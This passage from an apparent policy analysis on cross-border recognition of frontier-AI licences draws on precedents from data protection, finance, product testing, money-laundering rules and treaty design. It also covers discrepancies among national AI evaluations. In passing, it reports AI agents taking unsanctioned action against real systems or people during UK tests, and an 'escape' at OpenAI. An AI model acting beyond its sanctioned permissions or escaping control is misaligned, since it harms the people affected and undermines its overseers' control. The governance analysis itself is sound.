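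Both arrangements were annulled mainly because of the US government's powers, and would have been annulled even if companies had kept every promise. An AI regulator in C would likewise have to look beyond A's licensing statute and check, for example, whether A's government can order a developer to conceal an incident.

The Commission had negotiated the arrangements and was slow to give them up, which is a good reason to let another body end a recognition. In 2015 the Court also held that national data protection authorities must examine complaints even while an adequacy decision stands, although only the Court can annul the decision. C's regulator should likewise have to investigate a licensed model when someone brings evidence against it.

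### Financial equivalence

In finance, the Commission can act much faster. Dozens of provisions in EU financial laws let it decide that another country's rules are equivalent to the EU's, and it can withdraw most of these decisions on its own initiative. The laws set no common notice period, though banks and politicians in Britain often cited 30 days during Brexit.

In July 2019 the Commission withdrew its equivalence findings on credit rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore because they had not matched the EU's tighter new rules. A country that wants to keep an equivalence determination must therefore match later rule changes on which it has no vote.

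Switzerland's stock exchanges lost their status in the same month for a different reason. The Commission had granted it for only a year, extended it by six months and tied any further extension to progress on a broad political agreement between Switzerland and the EU. It let the status lapse without claiming that Swiss exchanges had become less safe. Switzerland had prepared by barring EU venues from trading Swiss shares, which moved much of the trading back to Zurich.

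British clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of derivatives, kept their access to the EU market after Brexit because European banks depended on them too heavily to leave quickly. The Commission recognised them temporarily and has extended that recognition twice, most recently to June 2028. C might be in the same position with A's models. If C's hospitals and ministries relied on one of them, C would find it very hard to use its right to withdraw recognition.

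### The 1998 agreement on product testing

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998 that did not change either side's product rules. Laboratories on each side could test products against the other's rules, and the importing side would accept the results. The agreement covered six sectors and included transition periods for regulators to gain confidence in each other.

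| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Took effect, with little trade at stake |
| Electrical safety | Failed, because the US workplace safety agency insisted on approving laboratories itself |
| Medical devices | Never fully operated |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled for over fifteen years, then worked after a rewrite |

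Mutual recognition worked for radios and cables, where a mistake usually means interference and regulators already relied on outside laboratories. It failed for medicines, where an agency would have to answer for deaths caused by someone else's mistake. Frontier AI is much closer to medicines in this respect.

The US and the EU rewrote the agreement's section on medicine factories in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assessed the EU's national inspectorates one at a time, and by July 2019 it had recognised all 28. It relies on their inspection reports but keeps the right to inspect a factory itself. Each side still decides separately whether to approve a medicine. So after two decades, the part of the agreement that has worked best for a dangerous product covers evidence but not licences.

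### Whether laboratories agree about AI models

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would probably be the first to recognise each other's AI test results. The network brings together the AI safety institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and has published three joint exercises.

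The November 2024 pilot is the most useful for this question because three institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public questions. Their results on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, far more than the margins of error of about half a point that the American and British teams reported. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how each team's software read the model's answers and how long an answer it allowed. After the teams shared code and logs, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States.

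Britain, Singapore and the United States reported different scores on a reading test because they chose to prompt the model differently. Britain gave it basic instructions and no examples, and reported 73.3. Singapore gave it four examples and reported 77.5. The United States had it reason step by step, worked longer on the instructions, and reported 82.7. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill with a limit of 80, only the American result would have kept the model off the market.

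A low score for a dangerous capability helps the applicant, and clumsy instructions or a short answer limit can produce one. A developer that can choose its laboratory therefore has a reason to choose the least thorough one. The July 2025 exercise on AI agents found more errors of this kind. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the hacking tasks that the models failed. In a separate strand on fraud and data leaks, two models that graded the agents' behaviour disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages.

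*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on about half the tasks in one set of 79 hacking tasks, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two careful laboratories that ran each task only once could therefore get different results by chance. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, so that choice mattered less than the pilot would suggest.

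The network published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. It advises evaluators to score answers consistently but to adapt their instructions when they want to know the most a model can do. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or a model's tendency to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or the interpretation of results. A frontier licence depends on most of these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round.

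Singapore and South Korea have tried a test design closer to what states need for recognising each other's licences. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), their institutes tested agents separately on the same scenarios, each using its own methods. In Singapore's runs of one scenario, two models scored 100 per cent for completing the work correctly and zero for handling the data safely. A state that accepts a foreign score therefore has to specify which measure it is accepting.

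Accepting another state's licence is also harder when the test questions are secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the American institute CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with the company Scale AI on a chemistry test and withheld the questions because models learn tests that circulate widely. C would have to accept scores on questions it had never seen, or receive the questions and add to the risk of a leak.

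### Agreements and laws on AI

The institutes also have bilateral agreements. Britain and the United States planned at least one joint test of a public model in 2024, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Britain signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026 to share information, do joint research and support the network, according to the Australian Government's summary (2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The announced aims of these agreements do not include accepting the other institute's results.

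National accreditation bodies, which check private laboratories and certifiers, already review one another through two international associations, IAF and ILAC, so that a certificate from one country can be accepted in another. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses membership in these associations as one measure of a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation. But accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent in a defined method, and the methods for testing dangerous AI capabilities are still unsettled.

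Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, if they meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. As in the 1998 model, the foreign body applies EU rules. The article covers bodies that assess high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself, so the article would not help a frontier developer.

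Some American states accept compliance with outside rules. California's Senate Bill 53 allows the state to designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies California's, and one that breaks it also breaks California's law. The state must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. The clause covers only federal rules, so California could not use it to accept a report filed in Brussels. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, accepted an impact assessment done for another law if the two were reasonably similar. Texas gives companies a defence if they find their own violations and substantially follow a recognised risk framework.

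California's clause is the best model for a treaty because it sets the minimum first and makes the outside rule enforceable in California. OpenAI wants a looser route, in which US states converge on common safeguards that Congress later adopts. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism".

### Safeguards for the accepting state

On this evidence, C could soon accept test results, as long as the code, logs and model version come with them. It could also accept some findings of fact about security, such as how many copies of the weights exist. It should wait for a written minimum standard and an audit before accepting licences. Even then, it needs ways to check the licences and to stop accepting them.

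A treaty should let a state suspend recognition of another state's AI licences immediately after an incident, as the Chicago Convention let states turn away the Boeing 737 MAX. The suspending state would have to name the incident and treat models from every country alike. The suspension could lapse after, say, 60 days unless an independent panel confirmed the danger. If a similar rule had applied to Switzerland's stock exchanges, the European Commission could not have used its recognition of them as leverage in an unrelated negotiation.

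C also needs a right to re-test, and the treaty has to give it access to the model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let Britain's institute test new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). A treaty could make recognition in C conditional on the developer giving C's evaluators the same access as A's. Some states could not re-test a model without help. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the network's three exercises.

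The treaty should say in advance how large a difference counts as disagreement. If two laboratories each run 100 independent tasks on a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent range for the difference between their results is

*1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.14*

or 14 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 tasks each, it shrinks to about 4 points. A larger gap should lead the laboratories to exchange code before either accuses the other of negligence, since that was how the three institutes found their errors in 2024.

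Outside evaluators need checks too. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets conditions that C could adopt for any report it accepts. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

Finally, C should be able to read a random sample of B's licence files. Suppose B has issued ten licences, three of them without a proper review, and C picks four files. The chance that all four are sound is

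*(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) = 1/6*

so C would find at least one bad licence five times out of six. C has to choose the files itself, and B should learn which ones only when C's officials arrive.

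## States that lack the means to license

In the three-state case, B's regulator approves every form because that suits B. Many governments could not do better even if they wanted to, because they employ no one who can evaluate a frontier model. Under a uniform minimum, such a state must find specialists, break the treaty, or pass the required law and leave it unused. Anti-money-laundering rules have put poor states in this position for decades.

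### Forty recommendations and two sets of scores

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 recommendations describe the laws, regulators and police powers a country needs against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Banks must identify their customers, for example, and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them through FATF or one of nine regional bodies.

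Small teams of legal, police and financial experts from other countries assess each jurisdiction and score it in two ways. For "technical compliance", they check its laws and institutions against each recommendation and rate them from compliant to non-compliant. For "effectiveness", which FATF (2013) emphasises more, they rate how far it achieves each of 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. According to a guide by the Isle of Man's gambling regulator (Isle of Man GSC), a low rating means the country achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all.

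Scores for law and for results can differ even in a rich country. Canada's law was partially compliant or worse on only four recommendations in its 2026 assessment, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). But its results were substantial on six of the 11 outcomes and moderate on the other five.

The gap between law and results is much wider in poor countries. By 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into law, FATF reported. In the least developed countries, however, assessors rated 84 per cent of outcomes low, FATF's president said in October 2026 (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Over 80 per cent of FATF members had a substantial or high rating for understanding their risks, compared with 19 per cent of the countries that belong only to regional bodies, according to the law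 firm Nyman Gibson Miralis's summary of FATF's 2022 review.

### What the grey list costs

FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to a plan to fix them. Countries that will not agree to a plan can go on a blacklist, which currently includes Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Grey-listing hurts a country because banks and investors become more cautious or leave. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that it does not oblige banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with the country.

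Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, tried to measure that cost. They collected quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data left 81 in the main estimate, of which 28 had been on the list. In simplified form, their model was

*capital inflow = α × listed + controls + the country's usual level + error*

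where *listed* is 1 in the quarters around the announcement and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the effect of listing. A statistical method called lasso chose the controls from 2,842 candidates, keeping those that helped to predict either inflows or listing. The estimate of *α* was −7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −10.5 to −4.6.

The percentages refer to quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so its inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower in each quarter around the listing.

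The estimate also depends on the length of the window around the announcement. It shrinks to 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side and grows to 8.2 per cent with four. Listings account for only about 0.7 per cent of the observations. Countries also get on the list because their institutions are weak, which may put investors off anyway, and no set of controls can fully rule that out.

A newer study for the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a smaller effect. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from that of what banks had already learned during the assessment. They put the fall in inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Capital inflows fell by about 2.5 per cent in emerging and developing economies but by 1.2 per cent in advanced ones, and only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect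 reversed after delisting. Both studies find a penalty, but neither shows that listing reduces money laundering, which Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not measure.

An AI grey list would put much less pressure on most poor states than a financial grey list does. Every country needs foreign banks, but a country with no plans for a large data centre has little to lose if AI developers avoid it.

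### Laws that states could not run

Critics say that FATF listing leads poor countries to pass laws they cannot apply. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of "superficial compliance" while imposing real economic costs. Superficial compliance is a plausible response to the incentives. A country that does badly in an assessment has normally had a year to correct its main weaknesses before FATF lists it. It can pass a law in that time, but it is unlikely to train investigators and complete a difficult prosecution.

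The list's history supports the critics. In February 2026 it had 22 names, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Namibia and Algeria (U.S. Treasury, 2026). It removed four more countries in October, leaving 18. Of these, 12 had been listed and removed before, according to the dates in Kida and Paetzold's appendix (Lebanon under an earlier version of the list). Some of the 12 probably returned because FATF became stricter, since its assessments concentrated on legal texts until 2013. But that also means FATF had been removing countries from the list on the basis of their statutes.

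FATF (2024) has since changed which countries it reviews first, starting with the round of assessments that began in late 2025. A country with poor results has priority for review if it is a FATF member, has a high income and more than two banks, or has a financial sector worth over $10 billion. The least developed countries normally get priority only if FATF finds that they pose a significant risk, and they can have two years to improve instead of one. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. In October 2026 it also agreed on tailored assessments for these countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

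All 40 FATF recommendations still apply to every country, but FATF now concentrates its limited attention and its main penalty on places where failure would affect the rest of the world. It adopted this approach only after more than twenty years of listing poor countries. An AI treaty could adopt it from the start.

### The gap in AI capacity

The published figures for AI institutes are a year or more old and hard to compare, but they differ widely. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, many of whom work on policy or on rules for other kinds of AI. In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, or C$10 million a year. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 fiscal year, although that institute has more frontier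 developers to examine than any other.

CAISI, the American institute, has also been the least stable, if Dean Ball is right about the dismissal of its head and the stop-work order in 2026. Evaluators who leave during such a period may not return, so the harm to the institute can continue after the order ends.

Most governments have no comparable institute. The World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI looked for public evidence of preparedness in 24 countries, using 22 indicators. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The report warns against treating its sample as a ranking.

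Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping of twenty middle powers, none of which hosts a frontier developer, found the same imbalance in their laws. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A state in this position could enact a grade 3 clause quickly, as poor countries did with FATF's recommendations, and be no better able to apply it.

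Large AI data centres are also rare. University of Oxford researchers counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025, about one in six. Epoch AI estimated that year that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large clusters it tracked, and China 15 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain because the data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Even so, well over a hundred states could not host a frontier training run today, so they have no such runs to license yet.

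### Developers' states, host states and the rest

| State | What the duty would ask | Staff it needs | Harm from a weak regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of frontier developers | Judge evaluations and security, follow up incidents, refuse or withdraw licences | Evaluators able to repeat a developer's tests | Greatest, because other states rely on its licence |
| Host of computing for foreign developers | Confirm that the lead state has licensed each large run, inspect the site, stop unlicensed runs | Site inspectors, data-centre engineers, lawyers | Serious if the lead state is careless or outside the treaty |
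| Neither | Forbid large training runs, report incidents and planned data centres | A few officials in an existing ministry | Small until someone builds a large data centre |

The countries in the first row need nearly all the scarce expertise. The United States and China build most of the leading models, and both can afford good evaluators, so a weak regulator in either would be a political choice. France and Canada are boundary cases. Mistral trains general-purpose models in France and Cohere does so in Canada, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both companies are below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A lower threshold would move both countries into the first row.

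The host states in the second row need different skills. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre campus in 2025, is becoming one. Its inspectors would have to know who is using the chips, for how long, and whether the lead state has licensed the work, and they would need the authority to cut the power. They would not have to decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A host's weakness is most dangerous when the lead state has refused a developer a licence, because only the host's officials can then stop the training run.

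For states with neither developers nor large data centres, the treaty needs a reliable sign that their position has changed, and electricity use could provide one. Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, roughly right for the chips of 2023. A developer with 30,000 of them would need

*10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days*

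and about 42 megawatts. Few customers use that much power, and a new grid connection of that size usually takes a year or more to arrange. A government with no AI specialists could still ask its grid operator to report such requests. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the technical body would have to lower the figure regularly.

A uniform minimum could be dangerous if it made every state run its own tests of hazardous capabilities. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's institute, one of the best staffed in the world, disclosed nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A ministry with two new recruits should not run such tests.

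### Five remedies

Phased deadlines are the usual concession to poor states, but they tend to slip. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property gave the least developed countries until 2006 to comply with most of its terms, and members have since extended the deadline to 2013, then 2021, then 2034. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked better. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, fourteen years longer than rich ones, and a fund financed by rich countries covered the agreed extra costs. An AI treaty could also tie the deadline to an event, requiring a state to have a working regulator before the first 40-megawatt AI site opens on its territory.

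Every party to the treaty should ban large training runs by default and lift the ban only once it has a regulator or has confirmed a licence from the lead state. Imposing duties only on host states would spare most governments the expense of licensing, but it would give developers a reason to build wherever the duties did not yet apply. A government can forbid a kind of data centre it does not have, whereas it could not forbid banks to prevent money laundering. The ban takes one page of legislation and no evaluators. It would hold back states that want AI investment soon, and they may resent having to build a regulator first when the United States did not.

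**A shared regional regulator** would spread the cost of staff, as regional bodies already do in aviation. If ten states jointly paid for an institute the size of Canada's, each would owe about C$1 million a year. But pooling does little when no member has evaluators to contribute, and the member with the data centre may press for leniency. Members could recruit evaluators abroad and give the regulator the power to stop a training run even if the host objects. The EU comes closest to having such a regulator, since its AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states. However, the EU had a common court and an executive with the power to fine companies long before it had an AI law, and no other region has both.

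An international body that inspects on request, like the monitoring service proposed for the IAIO, would give small states access to better inspectors than they could hire. But the states most in need of inspection may never ask for it. B, for example, earns money from its data centres and gains nothing from a critical report. Other parties could give such states a reason to ask by refusing to recognise licences from any state that had neither passed an audit nor invited the inspectors. This would work on B if its customers wanted to sell their models in A and C, but it would not affect a developer that wanted a model only for its own research.

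**Delegation to private evaluators** is the quickest remedy, and shipping has relied on it for generations through classification societies. The sinking of the tanker Erika showed the danger of having inspectors work for the shipowner. A state without specialists would also find it hard to recognise a poor report. The regulator, or a fund shared by several states, could choose and pay the evaluator and charge the developer a fixed fee. The regulator could also send the report to a second evaluator before accepting it. But there are few competent evaluators anywhere, and the same organisations may already be working for A. In that case B would do better to obtain A's report, with the test logs, than to pay for a less thorough one of its own.

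These remedies help states that want to regulate but can't. They would do little about a rich state that lets its own regulator decline, which is the most dangerous case in the table. FATF partly addresses this problem by assessing its founders by the same method as everyone else. It adopted a new report on the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December, according to The Tribune. But FATF's main penalty works through banks' caution, and investors are unlikely to shun the American market because of a bad report. An AI treaty would need other states to be willing to stop recognising American AI licences, even if they depended on American models.

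## Strict terms or many members

The United States may never sign a treaty that lets its members stop recognising American licences. Most clauses that demand a lot of members carry a similar risk of keeping some state out. Political scientists describe this as a possible trade-off between a treaty's depth (how much it makes its parties change their conduct) and its breadth (how many states join).

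### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

States mostly keep their treaty promises. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement. They blamed most breaches on vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness instead of punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the evidence but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras that lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals make as few mistakes as those in the next district. She concludes that rehearsals are pointless, but her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States also choose the terms they agree to, and they seldom spend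 years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

Depth, on this view, is the difference between what a treaty requires and what its parties would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the position when the treaty was signed or by projecting the earlier trend. A treaty that required frontier developers to publish a safety policy would have very little depth, because many of them already do. Compliance would be close to perfect but would be almost no evidence of safety.

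They illustrated the need for enforcement with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit as the cuts deepen. The threat of a return to high tariffs can deter cheating. If each country values next period's gains at 95 per cent of this period's, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threatened punishment of two periods, and even a permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment does not have to mirror the offence.

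For AI, each school fits a different kind of state. A government with three officials and no evaluators needs help, as the Chayeses would say, but one that licenses its own developers with little scrutiny to keep them ahead of foreign rivals needs a reason to stop, which technical assistance would not provide.

### Whether everyone must accept the same terms

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three scholars, argues that a group that starts with the few states keenest on cooperation and admits others later can reach deeper cooperation than one that includes everybody from the start, because reluctant states have less chance to water down the terms. The European Union, for example, began with six members and now has 27.

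Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) challenged an assumption behind this work, that all members must adopt the same policy. Under that assumption, admitting a reluctant newcomer lowers the common standard. The trade-off disappears if members can take on different obligations, because the newcomer can promise a little while the others still promise a lot.

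Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* They broke depth into design features and examined statistically how each was related to countries' participation. They had expected specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement to put countries off, but only specific obligations did. Participation was substantially higher in treaties that offered financial or technical assistance, and it also tended to be higher in those with procedures for settling disputes.

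If the result carries over, an AI treaty could include conformity audits without losing many members, while a detailed annex would deter some countries from joining. But governments also choose which treaties get monitoring clauses, and they may put them where monitoring is cheap, which is the same selection problem as in the orchestra example. The test also measures how many countries join, not which ones. An AI treaty with 150 parties but none of the leading developers' home states would do well on that measure but govern very few frontier models.

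### Six states with different limits

A small model shows how much depends on who joins. Suppose six states hold 50, 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2 per cent of the world's frontier computing. On an invented scale from 0 (no rule) to 10, the strictest licence terms they would accept are 2, 4, 6, 8, 8 and 10 respectively, so the state with the most to lose accepts the least. The treaty sets one level for everybody, and a state stays out if the level is above its limit. A crude score for the treaty is

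*score = share of computing covered × strictness*

| Strictness | Who joins | Share covered (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All six | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | All but the leader | 50 | 200 |
| 6 | The four smallest | 20 | 120 |
| 8 | The three smallest | 10 | 80 |
| 10 | The smallest | 2 | 20 |

The mild universal treaty and the stricter one that leaves out the leader have the same score, so the choice between them depends on what kind of harm the treaty is meant to prevent. If a single careless project could cause a catastrophe, the least strict state matters most, and the universal treaty is better because it leaves no state at zero. If terms below 3 amount to B's form with a name and a fee, the universal treaty achieves nothing and only the stricter one is worth having.

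The tie also breaks if developers can move. At level 2 they have nowhere outside the treaty to go. At level 4, if a fifth of the members' computing moves to the leader, which is outside the treaty, the members hold 40 per cent and the score drops to 160. If the second-largest state then leaves because it has lost a fifth of its industry, the remaining four hold 16 per cent and the score drops to 64.

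Movement can also work in the treaty's favour. If members refuse to admit models without an equivalent licence, the leader's developers would lose half the world's market, assuming that each country's share of the market is about the same as its share of computing. The shipping conventions have a similar rule, under which parties do not treat ships from non-parties more favourably. If losing that market persuaded the leader to accept level 4, the score would be 400.

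Now let obligations differ, as Gilligan proposed, with every state bound to the strictest terms it will accept:

*50 × 2 + 30 × 4 + 10 × 6 + 5 × 8 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 10 = 364*

This is far better than any uniform treaty that the six would sign unprompted. If a fifth of the computing in the five stricter states moves to the leader, the score falls only to about 331, because the computing that moves is still covered at level 2. But all of the gain over the universal treaty comes from the other five states, because the leader's terms are the same. Different obligations let those five accept stricter terms without making the leader any more willing to do so.

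The real distribution is more lopsided than the invented one. In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the United States has a share of about 75 per cent and China about 15. With those shares, the rest of the world would score 100 if all of it accepted level 10, while the United States alone would score 150 at level 2.

### What the Council of Europe gave up

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped to negotiate it although they are not members of the Council, and American negotiators were among those who wanted it to cover only public bodies. The convention opened for signature that September, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day.

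The convention requires governments to apply its principles, such as transparency and accountability, to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

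The last exclusion would badly weaken a licensing treaty. Training a frontier model is research on a system that nobody can use yet, so the treaty would not cover most of what a licence to train is meant to control. The exception for harmful testing would probably cover OpenAI's July escape, but only after something had gone wrong. The convention was drafted to protect human rights, not to license developers, so this is more a reason for care in borrowing its text than a criticism of the convention.

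The treaty's requirements for companies vary by party. EU law already requires more, while a state that chooses "other appropriate measures" could satisfy the clause with its existing policies. The concessions secured an American signature, but the United States is not bound by the terms until it ratifies them, and the administration that took office four months later rejects global frameworks for AI. The exclusions nevertheless remain in the text for every party.

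### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

By contrast, an agreement between the United States and China alone would have only two members but cover most of the world's frontier computing. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had already held a first round of the dialogue that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November for the next round, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the same timetable from the White House.

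The two sides then set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that session took place. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in September, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. Exchanging practices would not commit either government to requiring any test.

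Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

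None of this concerns licences, and its depth is close to zero. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business magazine, Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system, which is in effect the content of a licence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text on the incident channel defines an incident and who will answer at each end. A shared definition would be a small but real commitment that other states could later copy.

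The two countries also have few ways to punish each other for cheating on an AI agreement. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and the United States cannot use chips it already withholds as a threat. It could offer to relax the controls in return for verified licensing, but Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so such an offer seems unlikely.

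### Strict terms with a way out

A government may accept stricter terms if it knows that it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper from a July machine-learning workshop, applies this idea to a cap on training computation agreed by the NATO countries and China. The cap is a much heavier burden than a licence, so the agreement must do more to attract signatures.

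Finke proposes that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would decide whether to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

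The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on the fear that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to train at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would want to be free to respond before the outsider's was finished. The notice is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study the paper cites. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

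Finke compares eight earlier agreements, including nuclear, biological, naval, climate and ozone treaties. None specifies when its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits could end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. The United States used a withdrawal clause to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other states still dispute whether it legally left.

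An easy exit from a licensing treaty would weaken the duty to license most where it matters. A developer could gather data and build its data centre during the notice period, then begin an unlicensed training run the day after it ends. A notice period of a year or more would be reasonable for a duty that only requires developers to get permission, since a state worried about a rival can license its own developers quickly without leaving the treaty.

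### Four designs that mix strict and mild duties

A framework treaty with later protocols starts with general duties that nearly everyone can accept and adds strict ones in separate agreements that members may join or not. In the six-state model, a framework at level 2 and a protocol at level 4 without the leader would score

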